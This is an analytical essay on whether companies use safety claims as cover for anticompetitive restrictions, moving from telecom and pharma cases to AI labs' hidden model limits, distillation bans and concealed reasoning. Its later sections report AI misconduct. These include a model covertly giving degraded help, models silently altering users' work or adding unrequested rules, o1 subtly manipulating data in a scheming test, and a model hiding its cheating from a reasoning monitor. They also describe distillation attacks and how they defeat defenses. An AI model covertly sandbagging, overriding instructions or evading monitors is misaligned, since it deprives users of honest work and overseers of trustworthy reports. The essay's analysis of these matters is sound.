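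The FCC ended AT&T's general ban in 1968, when it ruled on the Carterfone, a device that connected a telephone call to a two-way radio. The user placed the handset in a cradle, so there was no direct electrical connection to the network. The FCC found that the device did no material harm and that AT&T's rule was unlawful because it prohibited harmless and harmful equipment alike. Telephone companies could still propose standards to keep dangerous devices out.

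AT&T then let customers connect outside equipment, but usually only through a protective device that they had to rent from the phone company. AT&T's own equipment didn't need one. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1970 that uncontrolled connections could harm the network, and that either protective devices or a certification program could prevent this. In 1975 the FCC chose certification, which let customers plug in approved equipment directly.

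So the danger AT&T cited was real, but a much milder rule was enough to deal with it. Evidence about its motives came out in an antitrust suit by Litton, a competing equipment maker. A jury found that AT&T had used the protective-device requirement to monopolize the market, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1983. The verdict covered AT&T's conduct after Carterfone, so it doesn't prove that the engineers who defended the original ban were insincere.

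### Suboxone and the safety of children

Reckitt Benckiser first sold Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, in the United States as a tablet. Its exclusive right to sell the tablet ended in October 2009, and in 2010 it introduced a patented film that dissolves under the tongue. In most US states, pharmacists can automatically replace a brand-name drug with a generic only if both come in the same form, so a patient prescribed the film would not automatically get a generic tablet. Switching patients to the film would therefore reduce the sales the company lost to generics.

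In September 2012, with generic tablets close to approval, Reckitt announced that it would withdraw its own tablets because children were swallowing them by accident. Its film version of the drug came in individual child-resistant pouches, while the tablets came in bottles. On the same day, Reckitt petitioned the FDA not to approve generic tablets without similar packaging.

In February 2013, the FDA refused Reckitt's request and approved the first generics. It noted that Reckitt had announced it would withdraw its tablets close to when generic competition was expected, and said that the company's own conduct undermined its claims about the danger. Reckitt had sold tablets alongside the film for two years, and kept selling them for months after the announcement. It could also have put its tablets in the child-resistant single-dose packs it wanted the FDA to require of its competitors.

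The danger to children was real, and single-dose packaging probably reduced it. But in 2020 a subsidiary of Indivior, which Reckitt had spun off to sell Suboxone, pleaded guilty to making false statements to the Massachusetts Medicaid program about the safety of Suboxone film around children. Reckitt and Indivior also paid a total of $60 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges over the scheme.

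Other drug companies have used safety programs to withhold samples. A generic maker has to test its version against the original, which it normally buys from a wholesaler. But the FDA requires restricted distribution for some dangerous drugs, such as Celgene's Thalomid (thalidomide), which causes severe birth defects. Generic makers accused Celgene and others of using these restrictions as an excuse not to sell them samples. A laboratory can handle such a drug safely without exposing pregnant patients to it, and the FDA was willing to confirm that a generic maker's precautions were adequate. At the end of 2019, Congress passed a law letting generic makers sue for samples.

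Reckitt's petition was one of many. In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti (2016) found that the FDA refused 92% of the petitions of this type that it decided between 2011 and 2015. Most came from brand-name companies that wanted the FDA to delay or reject a generic. A company can be sincerely wrong about a risk, so not every refused petition was necessarily a pretext. But filing can be profitable even when refusal is almost certain. If a petition delayed generic competition by a week for a drug with $1 billion in yearly sales, it would protect about $19 million of sales, probably many times the cost of writing it.

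### Apple's security and privacy rules

Apple reviews every iPhone app in its App Store and takes a commission of up to 30% on digital purchases. It says this control protects users from fraud and malicious software. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple, and in 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely accepted Apple's security argument. She found no violation of federal antitrust law but ordered Apple under California law to let developers direct customers to other ways to pay.

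When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple began charging a 27% commission on purchases made through such links, and showed customers a full-screen warning before they left the app. On April 30, 2025, the judge held Apple in contempt for willfully violating her order. In internal messages, employees had discussed how to make the warning more alarming, and one suggested that executives would love the phrase "external website" because it sounded scary. The judge also found that a finance executive had lied under oath, and referred the matter to prosecutors.

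Apple could have shown customers a neutral message saying that they were leaving for another company's site, a message the judge still allowed. It had also long let apps that sell physical goods, such as Amazon's, take card payments outside Apple's payment system. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but said the lower court had gone too far in banning every commission on purchases made through links to outside sites.

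The French case concerned privacy. Since April 2021 Apple, which sells advertising itself, has made other companies' apps ask permission before they track a user across apps and websites. This hurt companies that sell targeted advertising, and Meta told investors that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion.

On March 31, 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million. It found the way Apple had pursued privacy protection neither necessary nor proportionate, though it did not object to the aim. Apple's tracking prompt did not satisfy French privacy law by itself, so apps had to show users further requests. Users had to confirm consent twice but could refuse tracking once. Apple at first asked for no consent in its own apps, and later used a single prompt. France's privacy regulator had suggested modest changes that would have kept the protection and avoided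 the duplication. The authority could therefore find that the system favored Apple without deciding whether Apple cared about privacy.

### Which features separate the cases

| Case | Timing | Treatment of its own products | Cheaper alternative | Willingness to give up the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton dust | Followed medical studies | The rule bound the whole industry, which opposed it | More efficient measures, according to Viscusi | Never tested, since the gain is doubtful |
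| Philip Morris | Came as the company tried to repair its reputation | Cigarettes already on sale needed no approval | The same law without the industry's concessions | None that is known |
| DuPont | Followed new evidence, as a market for substitutes opened | The phase-out ended its own CFC business | None that protected ozone as well | Little, but a tax took part of the gain |
| SawStop | Began before the company had much to sell | Its own saws already complied | Better guards, which the CPSC found inadequate | One patent, offered late and on a condition |
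| AT&T | Long-standing ban | Exempt | Technical standards and certification | None until the FCC acted |
| Suboxone | Came as generics approached | Kept selling tablets for months | Safer packaging for the tablets | None |
| Apple | New fee and warning followed a court order | Lighter privacy prompts for its own apps | Neutral notices and simpler consent | None until courts and regulators acted |

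Timing is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. Reckitt began treating child safety as urgent when generics were about to arrive, which is suspicious. But DuPont gave up CFCs just as a market for substitutes was opening, and the world benefited. A new substitute makes a precaution cheaper and more profitable, so sincere and self-interested companies may well act at the same moment. It's more informative to ask whether anything about the danger changed at that time. A major scientific report came out around the time of DuPont's decision, whereas Reckitt had known about the risk to children for years.

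Exempting oneself and ignoring a cheaper alternative seem to be better signs of a competitive motive. AT&T and Apple did both, and Reckitt asked for packaging rules that it had not followed itself. But the authorities that ruled against these companies look for those features when they judge a restriction, so the features would be common among the restrictions they rule against even if they were poor evidence of motive.

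A company's offer to give up its gain from a rule is harder to fake, if the offer comes early and costs the company something. None of the seven companies made such an offer. SawStop came closest, and could have greatly strengthened its case by promising in 2003 to license its patents cheaply to everyone if the rule passed. It would have lost some royalties but removed the best argument against the rule.

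### Famous cases are not a random sample

These seven cases are famous largely because somebody sued, a regulator objected or an economist found a surprising result. A company that quietly removes a dangerous product and gains nothing from it rarely appears in such a list, so the cases do not show how often safety is a pretext.

Suppose companies impose 1,000 safety restrictions, and 100 of them are pretexts. If 20% of the pretexts become famous but only 1% of the sincere restrictions do, the famous cases will be 20 pretexts and 9 sincere restrictions. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that 69% of safety restrictions are pretexts, when the true figure is 10%.

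People can also keep citing well-known examples after the evidence for them has weakened. Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, listed the cotton dust standard among rules whose competitive effects had been shown to outweigh their direct costs, citing Maloney and McCormick. Hughes and colleagues published their contrary result the following year.

Bartel and Thomas studied how wages and profits varied with the burden of workplace-safety and pollution rules across US manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. Their study is more useful here because they did not choose industries for their scandals. Heavier regulation went with slightly lower profits in an industry with average company size, union membership and location, but with higher profits in the most unionized industries. Large companies had only a weak advantage in profits, and it disappeared above about 200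 workers per site. Bartel and Thomas concluded that regulation moved wealth from small, nonunion companies in the South and West to large, unionized ones in the North and Midwest.

Even this evidence gives no base rate for motives. Their data describe whole industries rather than individual companies, and they considered their profit figures inferior to their wage figures. They did not measure who had lobbied for the rules or why. Carrier and Minniti's count is closer to a base rate because it covers every petition of one type over several years, whether or not it became a scandal. A base rate for AI restrictions would need a similar list, drawn up before anyone knew which restrictions looked suspicious.

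## Restrictions aimed at people building rival models

AT&T and Apple exempted themselves from rules they imposed on others in the name of safety or privacy. Whether a company follows its own rule is also a test for AI labs' restrictions. It applies most directly to bans on customers using a model to build a competing one, because a lab could apply the same limit to its own researchers.

If a lab's restrictions are mainly meant to hold off rivals, we should expect it to exempt itself, because limiting its own research would reduce the lead it wants to protect. If its safety concerns are sincere, it is less clear what to expect. A lab that fears rapid progress by anyone should limit itself too, but one that fears only careless competitors will continue its own research and feel justified. People who judge restrictions by their fit and effects would ask for the lab's reason and then check whether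 the exemption follows from it.

Suppose labs exempt themselves from 90% of competitively motivated restrictions and 60% of safety-motivated ones. If the two motives are equally likely to begin with, an exemption raises the probability of a competitive motive only to 60%. A lab applying the restriction to itself is much stronger evidence, because labs do this in 40% of safety-motivated cases and 10% of competitive ones. That raises the probability of a safety motive to 80%.

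### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card. In one paragraph, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give weaker help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Willison (2026) reprinted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic's examples of the targeted work were pretraining pipelines, systems for spreading a training run over many computers, and AI chip design. The limit was easy to miss, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* listed only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as areas with safeguards.

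In those three areas, Fable 5 visibly handed flagged requests to a weaker model. Requests about frontier AI development stayed with Fable 5, but Anthropic made the answers worse. It named three methods as examples:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that reaches the model.
- *Steering vectors* are sets of numbers that a developer adds to a model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction.
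- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* retrains a small part of a model, or a small addition to it, instead of the whole.

According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the safeguard made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning, a problem it fixed before launch. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original card's promise that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests", which is hard to reconcile with a safeguard meant to make some answers less useful.

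Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, or fewer than 300 if 300,000 organizations used Claude. This narrow reach is little evidence of a safety motive, because few organizations build frontier models and a restriction aimed purely at rivals would be about as narrow.

The estimate also suggests that Anthropic gave up very little revenue. If revenue was proportional to traffic, the affected 0.03% would account for about $3.3 million of the $10.9 billion it expected for the second quarter. It probably lost less than that, because customers who didn't know their answers were worse had no reason to leave. A lab indifferent to safety could easily have accepted that loss to slow its competitors.

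### Two reasons that point in different directions

In the original passage, Anthropic justified the limit by the overall pace of AI development, citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development." In the revised card, it added a second reason, its worry about developers without comparable safeguards, which it had first set out in its February 2026 Risk Report.

If Anthropic had wanted to slow everyone down, it would have started with its own researchers, since the worry about pace applies at least as much to Anthropic as to anyone else. On June 4, five days before the release, it published an essay describing how AI was doing a growing share of the company's research and significantly speeding it up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic also reported "extensive internal use" of Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer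 safeguards, including to investigate a new way to steer models.

The worry about careless developers can justify an exemption for Anthropic, but a competitor with equally good safeguards should then qualify too. Anthropic was already setting up a way for vetted users to apply for the biology abilities that Fable 5 withheld. It offered AI developers nothing similar when it explained the limit that applied to them.

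Anthropic also didn't estimate how much the limit would slow a competitor. Elsewhere in the card, it judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff and had not doubled the company's pace of progress. These findings are consistent with the stated worry, because a model could speed up research by 30% without doing either. But a lab that had measured the effect on its own work could have used that figure to justify the limit.

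The card also presents the limit as a way to enforce Anthropic's contractual ban on building competing models, by keeping Claude from helping the developers most willing to break that ban. Those developers may well be careless about safety too, but the ban applies to all competitors, including careful ones.

In one section of the revised card, Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". That name fits a commercial purpose better than a safety one, but it may simply refer to the contract term that the safeguards enforced, so it is only weak evidence of a competitive motive.

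### What the critics objected to

Anthropic's account of its internal use supports Jeremy Howard's complaint that the company was hindering everyone's frontier research except its own. If the limit slowed competitors by 10%, they would fall about five more weeks behind each year, but Anthropic would reach any given level of ability no later than before. Such a limit reduces risk only if the danger comes from the companies that are behind, because it would not delay a dangerous system that Anthropic built first.

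Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, objected both to losing access to the best models and to how it happened. Goldman quotes him as calling it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Lambert concluded that Anthropic was against science and therefore against progress and safety. He builds models himself, so he had a stake, but he was also among the few people who could describe the harm firsthand.

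Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that Claude would become "a bit dumb" when asked for help with the AI part of Alzheimer's research. That was probably an exaggeration, because Anthropic had aimed the limit at building frontier language models and expected most AI research to be unaffected. He also objected more broadly that concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows science.

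Dean Ball warned that the policy strengthened the monopoly argument. His warning was about credibility, and he did not say he had come to believe the argument himself. Ball later joined OpenAI, but he worked at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, when he made the criticism.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" for not wanting others to develop frontier models with Fable or Mythos, even if its motives were partly competitive. He considered keeping the restriction secret a serious mistake. He is right that a company can reasonably decline to help its competitors. But if that is the justification, Anthropic should defend the restriction as an ordinary business decision and not ask for the extra trust people might give a safety measure.

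### What changed within two days

Anthropic gave in on June 10, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and had revised the system card by June 11. Requests about frontier AI development would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, like requests about biology or cybersecurity. Developers who connect their software directly to the model would get a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

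The restricted category remained. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would have been much better. Howard's complaint still applied, since Anthropic had not promised to limit its own research.

Anthropic said it chose an invisible safeguard because users can probe a visible one by rewording a request until the notice disappears. A visible safeguard therefore has to recognize many versions of the same request, so it takes longer to build and blocks more innocent users. An invisible one gives users no such feedback, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly and release the model sooner.

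This is a plausible engineering reason, though it partly reflects a wish to launch earlier. Anthropic was also willing to accept more false alarms to make its biology and cybersecurity safeguards visible, even though evading them could help somebody kill people. It is hard to see why the safeguards for AI research needed more secrecy than those did.

Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit, including its methods, in its own system card. A company trying to sabotage its competitors covertly would be unlikely to do that. The disclosure suggests that at least some people at Anthropic considered the limit defensible and did not expect the outrage.

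### Limits trained into Fable 5.2

Five months later Anthropic tried a different approach, which restricts its own staff to some extent. On November 9 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that during training it had limited the models' progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. These include improving language model architectures and optimizing *kernels*, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. Anthropic said both models perform at about the level of the older Opus 5.5 in these areas.

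Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, so the training limit applies to Mythos too. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5's original safeguard for anyone it chose, but an Anthropic engineer who asks Mythos 5.2 to speed up a kernel gets the same weakened ability as a customer. Anthropic said it had preserved related skills, such as ordinary machine learning research and studying models' internals. It kept visible fallbacks for a few topics, including kernels for certain unusual chips.

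The limit seems to be real. Breunig points to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. But a developer who wants help with such work can then use GLM-5.3 instead. The limit therefore does little to slow a careless developer or harm a competitor, and Anthropic loses some sales, so it doesn't look much like a strategy of raising rivals' costs.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on what other models its researchers can use. Its explanation covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but not models it keeps for internal use. It could have trained another version without the limit, or kept a copy from an earlier stage of training. Its later promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research implies that it uses such models for that purpose afterward. So it's unknown whether the training limit restricts Anthropic's research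 as a whole.

If Anthropic's researchers have no stronger model for this work, the limit slows the company's most valuable activity, which is good evidence of a safety motive. If they have an unrestricted version, Anthropic has again restricted everyone except itself, though more openly this time. The outside evaluators with employee-like access could probably find out by asking which models the kernel engineers use. Anthropic could also publish the answer, and the fact that it hasn't should lower outsiders' confidence somewhat.

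### The sabotage claims of November 2026

About two weeks after the release, users began accusing Claude of secretly damaging their work. Pietro Schirano, whose LinkedIn profile lists past contract work as an Anthropic engineer, wrote on November 24 that Claude models try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that Schirano had built a tool that sends such work to competing models. Many Reddit users said they had seen the same behavior from Claude and considered it anticompetitive.

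KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes how a developer called Astropulse compared a model that Claude had supervised for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. He also asked Gemini to audit his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools.

Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied the charge on X. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research while serving the model and hadn't trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and follows them too rigidly. He also said that some of the screenshots came from the outdated Fable 5 system card. Anthropic had issued no formal statement by November 28, according to KIberblick.

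Arbus had an obvious interest in denying the charge, but his accusers offered very little evidence. Breunig had seen screenshots and secondhand accounts, but no full session records or repeatable experiments. A single comparison like Astropulse's can't distinguish sabotage from an unlucky choice of settings. If users ran 100,000 AI projects with Claude and it made a harmful, unreported change by mistake in one of every thousand, there would be 100 alarming stories even without sabotage.

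Breunig also had a simpler explanation, which was that labs train models to make decisions without constantly asking, so the models change many things at once and often don't mention it. In his own experiments, Claude would treat an offhand remark as an instruction and alter several variables before the next run without telling him. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM, and wrote that even models with their guardrails removed fail this way. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved his problem.

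Confessions from the model don't help much either. Schirano said that Claude would admit to a mistake when he confronted it, but Breunig notes that models nearly always apologize to an angry user, even when the work was good. Gemini's audit has a related weakness, because a model asked to look for deliberate slowdowns may describe ordinary mistakes as deliberate.

Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating service, wanted Claude to build filters for race and estimated IQ. In a widely discussed complaint, he said the model silently added rules that ignored users' skin-tone preferences. If so, Claude should have refused openly or told him about the change. But Anthropic does not run a dating service, so the episode is better evidence of a model overriding instructions on ethical grounds than of a company hindering its rivals.

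A convincing test would give Claude and other models the same starting code, budget and instructions many times, both for AI projects and for equally hard work in other fields. Even if Fable 5.2 did consistently worse on AI projects, that would not prove sabotage, because Anthropic had announced that the model was weaker at some of that work. The accusers would also need to show that the model made working code worse, concealed those changes, and did this more often in projects competing with Anthropic.

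### Contract bans and the 2025 cut-offs

Long before Fable 5, the leading labs' contracts forbade customers to build competing models. OpenAI's terms of use have banned using its models' output for this purpose since at least March 2023. Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid using the service to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms for Claude are similar. Meta used to forbid developers to use Llama to improve other language models, but relaxed that rule in 2024.

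These bans bind only customers, and they treat careful and reckless competitors alike. They also cover any competing model, even one that poses no special danger. An ordinary commercial motive explains all of this, because no company wants to sell a rival the means to copy its product. The labs are also bound by one another's terms, so Anthropic can't freely train Claude on OpenAI's output. But a newcomer faces every lab's ban and has no comparable model of its own to fall back on.

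In 2025 Anthropic went beyond contract terms and cut off three kinds of customer:

| Customer | Anthropic's reason | Revenue given up | Exception for safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, a maker of coding software (June) | OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it, and computing capacity was scarce | Undisclosed | None announced |
| OpenAI (August) | Its technical staff had used Claude in breach of the terms | Undisclosed | Yes, and for benchmarking |
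| Companies with majority Chinese ownership (September) | National security, and the use of Claude to advance competing Chinese AI | Low hundreds of millions of dollars, as an executive told the Financial Times | None announced |

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained the restriction on Windsurf's access to Claude by saying that it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI, which was planning to buy Windsurf. Anthropic did not claim that Windsurf was dangerous. After OpenAI's purchase fell through and another company bought Windsurf in July, Windsurf's users regained full access to Claude. Anthropic therefore dropped the restriction once Windsurf's connection to OpenAI was gone, as we would expect if its motive was competitive. The restriction probably lost Anthropic little revenue, because it was short of computing capacity and could serve other customers instead.

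When Anthropic cut off OpenAI, Wired reported that OpenAI had been connecting Claude to internal tools to compare Claude with its own models, including on safety. OpenAI replied that such testing was industry standard and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would make an exception for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and later that month the two companies published safety tests of each other's models. This exception preserved most of the public benefit of access while denying OpenAI help with its products.

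In these two cases Anthropic openly gave commercial or contractual reasons. This makes its safety claims in other cases slightly more credible, because a company that used safety as an excuse for any restriction would probably have used it against OpenAI too.

The ban on Chinese-owned companies was more expensive. Anthropic's sales were running at about $5 billion a year in August 2025, so losing $200 million would have meant losing about 4% of sales. The ban applies to any company that is more than half Chinese-owned, including game studios and retailers that will never build a frontier model. Turning those companies away doesn't hold back a rival lab and may send it customers. But it does make sense if Anthropic feared that Beijing could force any Chinese-owned company to hand over data or access.

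But Anthropic also said it worried that these companies could use Claude to advance their own AI development, including through distillation, and to compete with American companies. It gained goodwill in Washington too, while it was asking for tighter export controls. The lost revenue is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic had some motive beyond immediate profit, but not that the motive was entirely safety.

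### Why secrecy is a separate fault

A lab that exempts itself from its own restriction has fewer reasons it can consistently give for it. Anthropic can't defend Fable 5's limit by saying that rapid progress is dangerous while using the same model to speed up its own research. It can argue that other developers are careless, and outsiders could test that reason by asking it to give access to any competitor whose safeguards an independent auditor finds at least as good as its own. A lab that refused would either be protecting its lead or trusting only itself. The test wouldn't show which, but customers and regulators would have good reason to object either way.

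Secrecy does harm even when a restriction treats everyone alike. If Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable 5 for its own researchers as well, the limit would not have been one-sided, but they would still have relied on answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. A contract ban is one-sided, but customers can read it before they sign and buy from another company instead.

Suppose a hidden safeguard flags 300 of every million requests, and 10% of those come from people doing harmless work. Thirty harmless requests then get a worse answer, and the people who made them can't appeal, try another model or correct their results. Everyone else who gets a bad answer also has to wonder whether it was deliberate. Breunig thinks this is why so many people believed the claims in November, five months after Anthropic made the limit visible.

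A hidden limit can also conceal a safety problem. Anthropic's Fable 5 system card lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way a *misaligned* model, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, could cause harm. Fable 5's original safeguard deliberately weakened such research. A developer who noticed the damage could not have known whether it came from Anthropic's policy or from a misaligned model that Anthropic needed to be warned about.

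Labs have good reason to hide the exact words or patterns that trigger a safeguard, since attackers would use that information. But they can still announce the restricted topics and notify the user, as Anthropic did for biology and cybersecurity on the day it released Fable 5.

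## Hidden reasoning

Many customers want to see a model's chain of thought, so hiding it affects them more than hiding the exact patterns that trigger a safeguard, which most users would barely notice. Labs have given several reasons for hiding the chain of thought, and each justifies hiding it from different people. An outsider can therefore test how well the policy fits the stated reasons by comparing them with who can't see the text.

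### OpenAI's argument in 2024

When it announced o1, OpenAI argued roughly as follows:

1. A model's reasoning may reveal what it is trying to do, so a monitor could read it for signs that the model is, for example, manipulating the user.
2. This works only if the text is readable and accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.
3. OpenAI therefore can't train the model to make its reasoning comply with policy or please users, because the model must be free to write its thoughts unaltered.
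4. Reasoning without that training may contain text that OpenAI would not accept in an answer.
5. Users should therefore see a summary and not the raw text.

Its list of factors, "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring", came only after that, along with an admission that the decision had disadvantages.

Later evidence supports the third step. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

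OpenAI also built a simple monitor. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that this monitor, another model, checked o1-preview's reasoning and answers for about 100,000 artificial prompts and flagged 0.17% as deceptive. In 43 cases o1-preview had made something up, usually a reference, and its reasoning suggested that the information was invented. A user who could read the reasoning would have known not to trust those references, so hiding it has a safety drawback as well.

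Willison objected for a similar reason. He builds software on these models, and said that hiding how a model had handled a complex prompt felt like "a big step backwards". OpenAI also bills customers for the hidden text as output. At first, developers who connected their software to o1 didn't even get the summary.

Some readers saw a contradiction in the announcement. OpenAI said it could not train policy compliance into the reasoning, but a few paragraphs earlier it had praised "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" as a way to teach the model values. It credited this method with making o1-preview safer. On difficult harmful prompts, o1-preview gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

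OpenAI's later account of its training mostly resolves this. It trained models on examples of reasoning that recalled and applied its safety rules, then rewarded good answers without showing the grader the reasoning. So the models learned to think about the rules, but OpenAI did not punish them for writing down bad thoughts. The original statement was still too strong. This training also weakens the fourth step, because reasoning that recites safety rules is less likely to contain something that users must not see.

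### Whom each reason excludes

| Part of the policy | Monitoring | Protecting users from raw text | Preventing distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not training the reasoning to look acceptable | Explains it | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it |
| Hiding it from the general public | Explains it partly | Explains it | Explains it |
| Hiding it from developers who ask for it | Doesn't explain it | Explains it weakly | Explains it |
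| Hiding it from outside safety evaluators | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Explains it weakly |

The need to monitor a model's reasoning is a reason not to alter that reasoning during training, but reading it afterward doesn't alter it. The best argument that monitoring also justifies hiding the reasoning is that publishing it would create pressure to clean it up. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, attributes this fear to OpenAI. If a screenshot of an ugly thought went viral, the company might start training such thoughts away and make the reasoning useless for monitoring. That is a sensible reason not to show raw reasoning to hundreds of millions of people, but it doesn't apply to an auditor who has agreed to keep the text confidential.

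OpenAI nevertheless withheld o1's raw reasoning from such an auditor, Apollo Research, which tested the model for *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. In one test, o1 subtly altered data to serve its own goal in 19% of cases. Apollo had to ask the model for short summaries of its reasoning, while OpenAI's own monitor read the raw text. Monitoring can't justify that difference, and fear of distillation hardly can either, since Apollo doesn't build competing models and a contract could have forbidden it to share the text.

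In 2025 OpenAI began letting outside evaluators read its models' hidden reasoning in at least some cases. METR read GPT-5's reasoning while evaluating the model, and Apollo studied o3's raw reasoning in a joint project with OpenAI. This is some evidence against the view that the restrictions are mainly meant to hold off rivals. It also shows that evaluators can have access without everyone else getting it.

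### How reasoning text helps a copy

Distillation has many legitimate uses, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out. Labs use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells distillation tools to its customers.

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. The answer to a hard math problem might be three tokens long, and training on it teaches a student model the result but very little about how to find it. If the student also trains on 5,000 tokens of reasoning, it can learn how to break the problem down, notice a mistake and try another approach.

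DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, measured the benefit of training on another model's reasoning when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It trained a mid-sized model on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning, and the resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 math competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work.

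In November 2026, OpenAI trained copies of one student model on coding and defensive security work by a stronger model. Some copies saw the stronger model's exact reasoning, and others saw summaries and final answers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the students with exact reasoning did better. But according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese account of the same experiment, the students trained on summaries did better after light reinforcement learning when they had only a little computing power for each answer.

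In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about hiding reasoning. They point out that researchers usually test a defense immediately after the copying, although a real competitor would keep training its model. After such training, student models that had learned from data easily available through current APIs improved as much as those trained on the full hidden reasoning. The researchers conclude that a defense probably fails if it reveals enough for someone to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

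The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI used only light further training and the advantage of exact reasoning probably shrinks as the student learns more for itself. If so, hiding the reasoning makes copying slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The delay could still be valuable to a lab with a lead of a few months, and it could also give defenders a few months to fix their software.

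Until recently, attackers could often extract hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, simulated attackers obtained protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

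These figures measure how much text leaks, and a copied model might not get worse in proportion to the text it loses. A campaign of 16 million exchanges would still yield 1.6 million after a 90% cut, twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student model. A 99% cut would leave 160,000, which would probably weaken the copy much more.

A lab could also show reasoning that is hard to train other models on. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed changing how a model picks its words so that copies trained on its reasoning turn out worse. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrote the reasoning after the model had produced it, to make it less useful for training and to add a watermark that could identify a copy. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, worked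 on making such changes harder to detect. Users would see more than a summary, but altered text is a less reliable record of what the model did, so it would be of limited use to someone checking for mistakes. The protection might also fail once a competitor trained further.

### The safety argument against copies

The labs now argue that stopping distillation is a safety measure. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the labs' joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, argues that copying a model's abilities without its safety measures makes misuse more likely. Anthropic made the same argument in February 2026, giving bioweapons and cyberattacks as examples. In October it wrote that companies had released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to their abilities, and accused the Chinese lab Zhipu of distilling American models' hacking skills.

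OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, has a section on why exact reasoning matters for cybersecurity. Its experiment supports part of the argument, because student models trained only on defensive work also gained general skills that would help with attacks. A lab could therefore block every request for help with hacking and still pass on some hacking ability through its model's reasoning on harmless tasks.

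This is a serious reason, and it fits the policy much better than monitoring does. A lab can't easily tell who will train on the text, so it would hide reasoning even from a polite developer with an ordinary project. But this reason fits the 2026 policy better than the original decision in 2024. OpenAI then rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low and its chemical and biological risk as medium, and judged that it could not enable non-experts to create biological threats. By that assessment, an unprotected copy of o1 would not have been very dangerous. OpenAI named competition as a factor at the time and did not mention unsafe copies.

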